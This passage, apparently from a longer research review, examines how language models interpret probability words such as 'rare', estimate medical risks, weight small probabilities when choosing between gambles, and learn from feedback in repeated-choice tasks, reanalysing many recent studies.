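The percentages the models wrote were different, and mostly worse. Llama's calibration error for heart failure was 77 points, so it must have given very high probabilities to patients who mostly did not have the disease. When the prompt included the patient's sex, the error fell to 1 point. A patient's sex shouldn't change the estimates that much, so the improvement probably came more from the wording of the prompt than from the medical information. On average, neither measurement was better than chance at distinguishing patients who had a disease from those who didn't.

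Both models are old and fairly weak, and newer ones may estimate risks much better. Even then, the two measurements would still be distinct, and training could change one without the other. How often a disease appears in training text could affect both, but outcome training usually rewards only the percentage a model writes and might leave the probability of "A" unchanged.

### Probability words in newer models

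Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on probability words, though neither included "rare". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 models convert 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into whole numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but tended to give higher numbers than people had in older studies, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models may have inflated negative words such as "unlikely" more than positive ones, but the evidence was weak.

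Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found something similar when models used these words about their own answers. They compared this usage with human ratings of 115 expressions and reported that "possible" often indicates much less uncertainty when a model uses it than when a person does.

Upward shifts of this kind can lead readers to underestimate a risk. If a model uses "unlikely" for a risk of 25%, a reader who takes it to mean 18% will be too relaxed. But the chatbots in Jackson and colleagues' experiment gave "rare" a lower number than people do, so a patient who reads that word in a chatbot's answer may imagine a bigger risk than the chatbot would give if asked for a number.

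Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.4's answer was within 5.0 points of the original number, and GPT-5.5's was within 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse than that.

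Even 4.5 points is far too imprecise for a probability of 0.1%. The test also could not have measured such small probabilities, because the smallest answer it allowed above zero was 1%, ten times the official maximum for "rare".

GPT-5.4 did best in the other study, *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, which tested how models describe numerical probabilities in words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates and had them choose one of seven descriptions, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether they chose likelier-sounding descriptions for higher probabilities, and penalized models that used only a few of the seven.

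GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and the next best model 0.78. It chose the same word every time it was given the same list, and it made little difference whether the list was about cancer, floods or restaurants. The score checks only the order of the words, so a model could do well while using all of them for probabilities that were too low. But when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the words with ranges that experts had set, GPT-5.4 was off by only 8 points on average, and its errors were split almost evenly between too high and too low. The other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the risk.

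GPT-5.4 was much worse at describing how certain an estimate was. A risk of about 5% might come from a list of numbers mostly between 4% and 6%, or from a list spread between 1% and 14%. The model mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" for both and scored 0.37. Its score rose to 0.57 when the researchers used a different measure of uncertainty. The lowest probability in the study was 5%, so GPT-5.4's success with likelihoods does not show that it can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

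### Inflated words, inflated risks or a dislike of small numbers

The best-supported finding is that models take "rare" to mean a far higher probability than the official definition does. All four chatbots did this, by factors of 16 to 60. But they had arguably learned the word's everyday meaning, and their numbers were even lower than that meaning implies. The mismatch with the official definition is a problem for patients reading drug leaflets, but it is not an error about any risk.

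Some of the inflation might come from models tending not to write very small numbers, though they sometimes do, as when GPT-4 gave 0.2% for breast cancer after a negative mammogram. Many models seem to favor the ends of the scale. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had models judge how likely everyday statements were, asking either for one probability or for five weighted ones, which were then averaged. In all 15 setups, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answers at the ends of the scale were 6.5 to 39 percentage points less common when models gave five probabilities.

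Part of that drop comes from the averaging itself. If a model gives 0% a weight of 0.6 and spreads the rest equally over 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, the average is 1.8%, even though its most likely answer is still zero. For a rare disease, averaging several estimates can therefore turn a figure that is too low into one that is far too high. The everyday statements had no correct probabilities to compare against, so the experiment can't show which method is more accurate.

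A model could also readily answer 0% or 1% but rarely anything in between. Giving a model the breast cancer patients' task would test this. If "rare" meant 4% when the model answered in percentages but 1 in 10,000 when it chose from a list of smaller odds, much of the apparent inflation would come from the answer scale.

The evidence that models overestimate the risks themselves is weaker. GPT-4's results on rare diseases come from three cases, one of which it probably misdiagnosed. More recently, *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* found that most models working alone overestimated EuroSCORE II, a score for the risk of dying after heart surgery. But the models had to extract details from patients' records and apply a complicated equation, so a model could get the score wrong without misjudging how risky surgery is.

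An overestimate may also reflect caution. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a model's predictions with those of intensive care specialists about which patients would develop a dangerous complication after bleeding around the brain. The model's probabilities were slightly too high in the later stages, and it called patients "low" risk much less often than the specialists did. It therefore missed fewer of the patients who developed the complication, but it also raised more false alarms. It was no better than the specialists at distinguishing patients who would develop the complication from those who wouldn't. Most of the difference was in the cutoff for "low" risk, which is closer to a choice than to a belief about how often the complication occurs.

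## Models choosing between gambles, from stated odds and from lists of outcomes

Choices between gambles with stated odds can show how a model weights probabilities, separately from any errors it makes in estimating them. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik asked 20 language models and 360 people in the United States to choose from the same three pairs of options.

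| Pair | First option | Second option | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

Each pair also came in a version with losses instead of gains. Some questions stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, which a computer had drawn at random using those odds. The researchers also varied the order of the options and whether they asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every one ten times.

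### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues compared the models and people with a hypothetical payoff maximiser, who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The payoff maximiser picks the first option in pairs 1 and 2 and the second in pair 3, and reverses these choices when the payoffs are losses. For each version of a question, the researchers calculated how often a model, or the group of people, chose a given option. They then correlated those rates with the payoff maximiser's choices.

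Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations with the payoff maximiser of between 0.86 and 1. Those the researchers call conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) all had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14.

The figure for people is so low partly because of the choice of gambles. Someone who followed Tversky and Kahneman's curve and valued money in proportion to its amount would take the sure 3,500 in pair 2 and the 10% chance of 7 in pair 3, and the payoff maximiser would do the opposite in both. That person's correlation on the six questions with stated odds would be −0.33. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they chose pairs likely to bring out human departures from the benchmark. Pair 1 is also a hard test, because the average payoffs of its options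 differ by only 1%. A model that chose at random on pair 1 and matched the payoff maximiser on the other two pairs would score 0.82 on those six questions.

Correlation also doesn't measure how strongly someone prefers an option. A group that chose the better option just 55% of the time on every question would still score 1.

The conversational models were not especially human-like either. Of the seven commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42. Conversational models often changed their answer when the two options swapped places or when gains became losses. People changed their answers less often in both cases, which made them more like the reasoning models.

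Other models show a similar split. According to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when its average payoff was higher than a sure amount and 3% of the time when it was lower. For the older GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 83% and 54%. The gambles seem to have had even odds, so these results show how closely the models follow average payoffs but don't test how they treat rare events.

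### When a list replaces the odds

When the prompt listed past payoffs instead of stating the odds, all the commercial models chose less like the payoff maximiser and more like people. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was large for the conversational models and for most of the smaller, open-weight reasoning models. People, by contrast, chose more like the payoff maximiser when they read lists.

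Small samples explain much of the human description–experience gap, but probably not the conversational models' shift. In pair 3, the 10% chance of 7 is the worse option. But if the two lists are independent, it has the higher average about 41% of the time when each list has 20 payoffs, and 35% of the time when each has 100, so a model that averaged the lists perfectly would often pick it. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still stayed close to the payoff maximiser, so the researchers presumably based that benchmark on the averages in the lists. If so, a conversational model that departed from the benchmark was misusing the payoffs it was shown.

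Difficulty with counting is another possible cause, since a model that has to answer with a single letter can't write out its working. But a longer list should be harder to count, and the commercial conversational models were closer to the payoff maximiser when the list had 100 payoffs than when it had 20.

Reading a list once is also very different from learning by choosing. The model doesn't decide what to sample or when to stop, and it earns nothing along the way. The whole record stays in the prompt, so the task requires little memory. The closest human comparisons are the group in Klingebiel and Zhu's study who read a written record of someone else's draws and the participants in Cubitt and colleagues' study who could see every card. People who choose repeatedly and see the result after each choice are a much poorer match.

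### Similar curves, different choices

To describe the choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues fitted the weighting function together with a value for money. In their formula, a chance p of winning x is worth

u = w(p) × x^σ

where σ (sigma) is 1 for someone who values money in proportion to its amount and lower for someone who cares less about each extra dollar. The probability of choosing the first option is then

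1 / (1 + e^(−β(u₁ − u₂)))

where β (beta) measures decisiveness. With β near 0 every choice is a coin toss, and with β at 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed, even a tiny difference in value settles the matter. They estimated β separately for gains and losses. Here are the values of γ, which is below 1 when small probabilities count for too much:

| | γ from stated odds | γ from lists |
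|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 |

With stated odds, GPT-5.1 behaves like a payoff maximiser and people don't, even though they have almost the same γ and the same σ of 0.87. Pair 2 shows how this can happen. If we count 5,000 as 1, the sure 3,500 is worth 0.7^0.87 = 0.733. The 80% chance of 5,000 is worth 0.737 with GPT-5.1's γ and 0.727 with people's, so the small difference in γ is enough to change which option is worth more.

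The chance of gambling also depends on decisiveness, β, which measures how reliably a chooser takes the option it prefers. GPT-5.1's β for gains is 1,000, so its narrow preference for the gamble becomes a 97% chance of taking it. People's β for gains is 96, and their narrow preference for the sure amount leaves a 36% chance of gambling. For losses, people's β falls to 0.01, so their choices are close to coin tosses. GPT-5.1's β for losses is 802, and the formula predicts that it takes the smaller sure loss about 95% of the time.

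The match in γ may also be a coincidence, because three pairs of gambles barely constrain γ. The 95% interval for people runs from 0.01 to 2.21. GPT-5.1's interval, 1.14 to 1.22, doesn't contain its own estimate of 0.81. The researchers calculated the intervals by refitting the formula to simulated choices, and the refits evidently produced a different solution that fit about as well. A second version of their formula gives GPT-5.1 a γ of 1.16 and a σ of 1.33, close to the middle of the intervals.

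Both solutions make the same choices as a payoff maximiser. In the table, a number above 1 means the first option in the pair is worth more.

| Setting | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Weight of a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.81, σ = 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.96 | 2.4% |
| γ = 1, σ = 1 (payoff maximiser) | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 1% |
| γ = 1.16, σ = 1.33 | 1.02 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.5% |

GPT-5.1's choices from stated odds are therefore consistent with overweighting rare events, underweighting them or weighting them correctly. The weight on a 1% chance differs by a factor of almost five across the settings, but none of the gambles included a 1% chance.

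This probably also explains why the reasoning models' γ rose to about 1 when they read lists. Each random list has its own frequencies, so the 48 basic list questions test the curve at many more points than the six with stated odds. GPT-5.1's interval for lists is narrow, from 0.96 to 1.02. Its choices hardly changed, so the rise in its γ from 0.81 to 0.99 is more likely due to better measurement than to a description–experience gap.

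If conversational models had the human gap, their γ should also be higher with lists than with stated odds. It rose for Claude Haiku 4.5 but fell for the other three models. The falls are also weak evidence, because the formula describes these choices poorly, with correlations of only 0.45 to 0.58 between predicted and actual choice rates. People's γ rose from 0.79 to 0.92, close to Klingebiel and Zhu's 0.78 for stated odds and 0.94 for written records, though both studies have wide intervals.

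### Which stage of training makes the difference

To find out what separates the two groups, Ge and colleagues compared different versions of the same open-weight models. The general version of Qwen2.5-7B belonged with the conversational models, and the version with extra training in mathematics with the reasoning models. With stated odds, γ changed only from 0.75 to 0.82 between the two versions, but β for losses rose from 0.01 to 403. The larger Qwen3-30B showed a similar jump in decisiveness. The researchers concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was the key difference.

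The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo 3 models at several points in training, which allows a closer look. This table shows γ from stated odds after each stage that followed pretraining (imitation of example answers, preference training and rewards for checkable tasks):

| Model | After imitation | After preference training | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (conversational) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
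| Olmo 3 7B Think (reasoning) | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (reasoning) | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of preference training or of the reward stage, and suggest that the reasoning and conversational models began to differ during imitation training. The conversational 7B model started from the version of the reasoning model that had just finished its imitation stage, and a further round of imitation was apparently enough to make its choices less consistent.

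There was "no systematic effect", but one model did change substantially. When Olmo 3 7B Think read lists, its β for gains rose from 22 after imitation to 1,000 after preference training, and the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's choices rose from 0.61 to 0.96. The 32B model's correlation rose only from 0.95 to 0.99, so the large change may be peculiar to one small model.

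Six of the 20 models are these unfinished versions, which leaves only 14 finished ones, several of them closely related. The simplest prediction from the human research is that pretraining on human writing is enough to produce a human-like curve. The study can't test this because all of its models had further training after pretraining.

### Why studies of models disagree

Other researchers have reached very different conclusions about how models weight probabilities. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 35 pairs of gambles from an experiment in Vietnam, where people's γ was 0.685. They estimated a γ of 0.58 for Mistral 7B and 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both similar to the human value, but 2.89 for GPT-5 Mini and 3.65 for Qwen2.5-7B, which would mean that those two models almost ignore small probabilities.

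Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that Qwen3-4B barely distorted probabilities when it could reason before answering. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that all the models it tested distorted probabilities more than people did, treating unlikely events as less likely than they were.

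Some of this disagreement comes from fitting. Ge and colleagues fitted several formulas to the same choices, all from stated odds, and got these values of γ:

| | Separate β for gains and losses | One β, plus loss aversion | β fixed at 1, plus loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 1.30 | 0.69 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

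Loss aversion is a number that makes losses count for more than gains of the same size. In a choice between two losses, it multiplies both options equally, so raising it has the same effect as raising β. Every gamble in the study involved only gains or only losses, so loss aversion and β are hard to separate. Ge and colleagues think the other numbers in the second formula became distorted to compensate, and they prefer the first formula. GPT-4.1 underweights small probabilities in two columns and overweights them in the third, so the often-quoted 2.17 is weak evidence of how it treats rare events.

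Wang and colleagues used a choice rule like the one in the last column, with no separate measure of decisiveness, so fitting a model that almost always gives the same answer may require extreme values of γ or σ. By their own criteria, the theory did not adequately describe two of the seven models. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, one choice seems to have been between red boxes and boxes of another colour. The best strategy in such a task is to choose the more likely colour every time, but a fitted curve could make this look like exaggerating the odds.

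Models also differ in how consistently they choose. Tak and colleagues tested whether models' choices followed basic rules of consistency, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Models did better when they could reason first, and without reasoning they broke the rules so often that the researchers estimated a weighting curve only for a model that reasoned. A fitting program will return a γ even for a model with no stable preferences, and that γ will look as precise as one from a consistent model.

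Results also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues turned off reasoning in the open-weight models. They let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash work through each problem but told them not to calculate average payoffs, because experimenters usually want people to answer quickly and intuitively. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but it also rules out what a reasoning model would normally do. GPT-5 Mini's 2.89 and GPT-5.1's near-perfect payoff maximising could both be accurate results for models given different instructions.

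When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that it was afraid, it stopped gambling almost entirely, and the curve fitted to its choices gave even high probabilities a low weight. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to those that maximise payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that improvement. Petridis and colleagues found a similarly mixed effect when models translated probability words into numbers. Asking for an explanation made the answers steadier but not necessarily more correct, and at least two models began to misread the task or reverse the scale.

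### Odds in words

Wang and colleagues also tested whether γ stays the same when the odds are given in words. They first measured the percentage each model treated as equivalent to each of 14 expressions. The model chose between, for example, a 30% chance of a prize and an "unlikely" chance of the same prize, and the researchers looked for the percentage at which it chose the two equally often. They then replaced each pair of probabilities in the gambles with the two closest expressions. If a model treated "somewhat unlikely" as 32% and "highly likely" as 68%, those expressions could replace probabilities of roughly one third and two thirds.

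The models mostly agreed on the order of the expressions, and σ stayed fairly stable when words replaced numbers. Loss aversion and γ changed more. For most models γ went up, as if small probabilities counted for less, and for some smaller models the estimates hit the limits the researchers had set. The estimates for larger models also changed, but less.

The results support the researchers' conclusion that a fitted γ isn't a stable trait of a model, but they show less clearly how much the models' behaviour changed. Since γ values as far apart as 0.81 and 1.16 can produce identical choices, a small change in a few answers might change the estimate a lot. A model may also read "unlikely" differently in a complicated gamble than in a simple comparison with a percentage.

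The test covers no truly rare events. The least likely expressions on the list, "very unlikely" and "highly unlikely", mean about 10% to people.

### Rarer events and larger decisions

The rarest outcome in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* also has a probability of 10%, and it appears in only one of the three pairs. A 10% chance just meets the usual definition of a rare event, but it is 100 times as likely as a 0.1% chance. With a γ of 0.79, a 10% chance is weighted as 14.7%, a modest distortion. The same curve would weight a 0.1% chance at more than four times its probability, but the data include no outcomes that rare.

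Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested a probability of 0.1% with two of Kahneman and Tversky's original questions. One is a choice between a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 and a sure gain of 5, and the other is the same choice with losses. Most people choose the gamble in the first and the sure loss in the second, as if they overweight the 0.1% in both cases. The researchers asked each model 100 times.

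None of the four large models that Bini and colleagues focused on ever gave the human pair of answers. GPT-4 gave the answers the researchers classed as rational 92% of the time, Llama 3 70B did so 28% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. In a similar question, the researchers counted the cautious option as rational both times. If they did the same here, Claude and Gemini must have gambled on the rare loss every time, as someone who underweighted the 0.1% would, because both the rational and the human answers involve accepting the small sure loss. But the two options have the same average, so a model that compared averages would have had no reason to prefer either, and the wording or order could have determined its choice.

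All four models date from 2023 or 2024. They often resembled people in other preferences, such as whether to avoid unknown odds, and larger and newer models did so more. A model can therefore resemble people in many of its attitudes to risk without weighting small probabilities as they do.

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to interpret, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. When offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10, the models mostly treated the choice as an arithmetic problem and picked the option with the higher average payoff. They were more cautious when the prize was at least $1,000. Across five such gambles, their valuations averaged about a third below the average payoffs.

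Two of the five gambles offered a 1% chance of a large prize, $10 million in one and $1 billion in the other. The first is worth $100,000 on average. Grok 4.20 preferred it to a sure $30,000, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised taking the sure amount. Claude pointed out that a person would have a 99% chance of getting nothing and couldn't repeat the gamble.

Preferring the $30,000 doesn't require underweighting the 1%. Someone with γ = 1 would take the $30,000 if their σ were below 0.79, though with a σ of 0.87 they would value the gamble at about $50,000. The preference does count against strong overweighting, because with a σ of 0.87 and Tversky and Kahneman's weight of 5.5%, the gamble would be worth about $360,000. Fish and colleagues combined the five gambles into one score and didn't report the 1% cases separately, so these three answers are only illustrations.

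Choices between gambles may also be a poor guide to how a model handles risk elsewhere. Fish and colleagues had people write about real dilemmas, such as whether to leave a job for an uncertain new career, and measured how risky the models' advice was. The models' choices between gambles didn't predict this, but their answers to a questionnaire did, even though it asked about activities a model can't do, such as skydiving.

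In many real decisions, a model also has to judge the risk before acting on it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured these two steps separately. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone, sorted emergency patients by urgency and chose investments. In each task they first rated the danger and then picked one of five actions, from cautious to bold. After adjusting for how dangerous each model thought the situations were, five of the models ranked in nearly the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. The tasks stated no odds and didn't focus on rare events, but the same method could distinguish a model that overestimates the chance of a rare disaster from one that gives that chance too much weight when choosing.

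A 1% or 0.1% chance of a small prize would be a simpler test of weighting alone, because the value of extra money hardly matters when the prize is small. Fish and colleagues offered small prizes only at chances of 25% or more, and used 1% chances only for prizes of at least $10 million.

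## Models learning from feedback within a conversation

A language model can also choose repeatedly and see the result of each choice, as people do when they decide from experience. Unlike in training, the model's parameters don't change. Each result is added to the text that the model reads before its next choice. A new conversation starts without that text, so the model loses what it learned.

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Idan Horowitz and Ori Plonsky gave tasks of this kind to 110 people and two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They all chose 100 times between two options without being told the odds. Feedback after every round showed what they had earned and what the other option would have paid.

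In two of the four tasks, one option always gave 0 points and the other was a gamble with a rare outcome. The first gamble won 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise lost 10, so it averaged 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points. The second lost 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise won 10, so it averaged +0.1. Anyone who knew this and wanted the most points would always refuse the first gamble and always take the second.

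The models received their past results either as earlier messages in a chat or as a complete list in every new prompt.

| | Took the losing gamble | Took the winning gamble |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% |
| People | 71% | 28% |

Horowitz and Plonsky concluded that people and models both choose as if they underweight rare events, and that models do so more. This holds for the losing gamble, although 74% and 71% are very close. With the winning gamble, only Gemini was more extreme than people, and GPT-4o mini took it about half the time in a chat. The researchers didn't ask for estimates of the odds, so the results don't show whether the models underestimated the rare outcome.

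### Copying the last outcome

Horowitz and Plonsky compared every choice the models made with those of three imaginary players to find out how the models were choosing. The recency player picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. The win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its choice if it earned points and switches if it didn't, regardless of what the other option paid. The fictitious player, whose name comes from game theory, picks the option with the higher average payoff so far.

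The recency player can seem to underweight rare events without having any view of how likely they are. Suppose the losing gamble has just won, and then pays the following over ten rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | −10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recency player picks | gamble | gamble | gamble | gamble | 0 | gamble | gamble | gamble | gamble | gamble |

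The player gambles in nine of the ten rounds, including the one with the big loss, and then sits out a round in which the gamble wins. It would make the same choices if it knew that the chance of a loss was exactly 10%, or if the loss were 10 million points. With the winning gamble, the player refuses in nine rounds out of ten, including the one with the prize, and gambles in the round after it.

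The models' choices matched the recency player's in 81% to 98% of rounds with the losing gamble, compared with 67% for people. But anyone who gambles often will agree with this player often. Someone who gambled in 71% of rounds, regardless of the last result, would match it at a rate of

0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1 = 67%

which is the same as people's actual rate. The table compares each actual match rate with the rate this formula gives.

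| | Losing gamble: actual | Losing gamble: by chance | Winning gamble: actual | Winning gamble: by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 91% | 76% | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 98% | 82% | 76% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 94% | 78% | 96% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 81% | 69% | 93% | 77% |
| People | 67% | 67% | 69% | 68% |

The models clearly responded to the last outcome, with one partial exception. When GPT-4o mini faced the winning gamble in a chat, its choices matched those of a win-stay, lose-shift player 92% of the time. That player always switches after choosing the sure option, because 0 points is not a win, and usually switches after gambling, because the gamble usually loses 1 point. It therefore mostly alternates, and gambles in 1/1.9 = 53% of rounds. So GPT-4o mini's gambling rate of 49% doesn't show that it gave the 10% chance the right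 weight.

The clearest evidence of copying comes from a task with no rare event. In half of the rounds, one option gave 9 points and the other gave 0. In the other half, the first gave 0 and the second gave 6. In a chat, both models made the same choice as the recency player 100% of the time, to the nearest percentage point. They chose the first option, which was better on average, only about half the time, while people chose it 65% of the time. The models therefore earned an average of 0.75 points a round less than they would have by always choosing it.

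### How people reached a similar average

People's choice rates look more like those of someone who relies on a few rounds from anywhere in the game. Someone who recalled three rounds at random and picked whichever option did better in them would take the losing gamble 73% of the time (0.9³) and the winning one 27% of the time. These rates are close to the actual 71% and 28%, though other rules could produce the same averages.

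People were also more likely to switch after a surprise, whichever option they had picked. When the gamble that could lose 10 points did so, 33% of those who had taken it switched away, compared with 22% after a win. Among those who had played safe, 58% switched to the gamble after seeing it lose, compared with 48% after seeing it win. These reactions partly cancel out, which helps explain why people seemed to ignore the last outcome.

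The rare event's influence on people was weakest three rounds later and then grew. Erev and Plonsky attribute this delayed, wave-like response to a search for similar past moments. The models reacted most in the next round, and their reaction had almost vanished by the round after that.

Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, including the digits of a payoff. This casts doubt on Horowitz and Plonsky's suggestion that models lack surprise reactions because they have no expectations about outcomes. With an open-weight model, researchers could check whether the model assigned a low probability to a loss of 10, and whether losses with lower probabilities changed its next choice more.

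They also predict that people would notice a real pattern in the payoffs and models would not. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) supports the prediction about models. In one of its tasks, the reward moved between two options every two rounds, and no model recognised the pattern over 20 repetitions. But the models in both studies are old, and newer ones might do much better.

A human-like average could also come from imitating people in published experiments. In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B became more or less averse to losses depending on what they had just read about other people's choices. A report on 43 people influenced them about as much as a report on 10,583. But imitation doesn't explain Horowitz and Plonsky's results well, because their prompts didn't describe other people's choices and the models' round-by-round behaviour was very unlike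 people's.

### Models that hardly ever switch

Horowitz and Plonsky suspect that the recency bias comes from predicting the next word, since the most recent text usually matters most in a conversation. If that were the whole explanation, other models should have the same bias. But Wang, Ward and Zhang found nearly the opposite in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 (*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, 2026).

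Their models chose 100 times between two planets that sometimes held gold coins. At the least random settings, when each planet had a 25% chance of coins, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. A win-stay, lose-shift player would have switched after every failure. The researchers also fitted a running value for each planet, much like the one Hertwig describes for people, except that each new payoff always got the same weight. The typical fitted weights were between 0.09 and 0.33, where a weight of 1 would mean that only the latest payoff counted.

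The feedback may explain much of the difference. Horowitz and Plonsky's models always received the payoff from the option they hadn't chosen, which could prompt them to switch whenever that option did better. The models searching for gold received only their own results, so a model that kept choosing one planet got no information about the other. The two studies also used different models, so feedback may not be the only cause.

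Staying put also did little harm in this game. In one version, both planets had a 25% chance of coins, so neither was better. In a second version, one planet had a 75% chance and the other 25%, but the models almost always started with the better one. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) shows the harm more clearly. Over 50 rounds, a model had to decide which of two other agents to give a job to. The models usually settled on one within the first few rounds and kept to it, even in the many runs where they had picked the worse agent.

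A model that rarely switches could also appear to underweight a rare loss. If it started with the losing gamble, it would choose that gamble in nearly every round, even more often than the recency player. But if it started with the safe option, it would hardly ever gamble, so the average over many runs would depend mostly on the first choice.

### Penalties that models learned to avoid

Five other models did learn to avoid options with occasional large penalties. Hao Li and colleagues gave them the Iowa Gambling Task, with new wording and payoffs, in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. Players drew 80 cards from four decks. The two decks that paid most per card also had penalties large enough to make them the worst in the long run. By the last ten rounds, all five models mostly chose the other two decks, and over the whole game they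 did better than 120 people.

The two good decks had the same average payoff, but one had rarer, larger penalties. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred that deck, as we would expect if they underweighted rare penalties. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, preferred the other. This resembles the split between conversational and reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, where models read a list of past payoffs once. However, since the average payoffs were equal, a slight dislike of larger penalties could explain the reasoning models' choice.

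### Gathering evidence and combining it

Someone who learns from experience has to decide what to sample and then work out what the sample means. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates these two steps. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the 90% button. The presses earn nothing, so the only reason to press a button is to learn about it.

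Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the odd one out, compared with any other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A good player therefore has to give a rare result much more weight than a common one. Two reds and a green leave the odds at 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2, or about 0.65 times what they were, so the button is less likely to be the odd one out than before, even though it has mostly shown red.

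The best possible player is right 67.8% of the time. For each real player, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often perfect reasoning from the same presses would have given the right answer. The gap between that figure and 67.8% is the accuracy lost to poor sampling, and the rest of the player's shortfall comes from misusing the evidence.

| | Lost through sampling | Lost through combining evidence |
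|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People and reasoning models did about equally well overall, but for different reasons. Letting the models reason for longer recovered 10.9 points on combining evidence but only 3.0 on sampling. This matters for rare events because even perfect reasoning can't make up for a sample that doesn't include the rare outcome.

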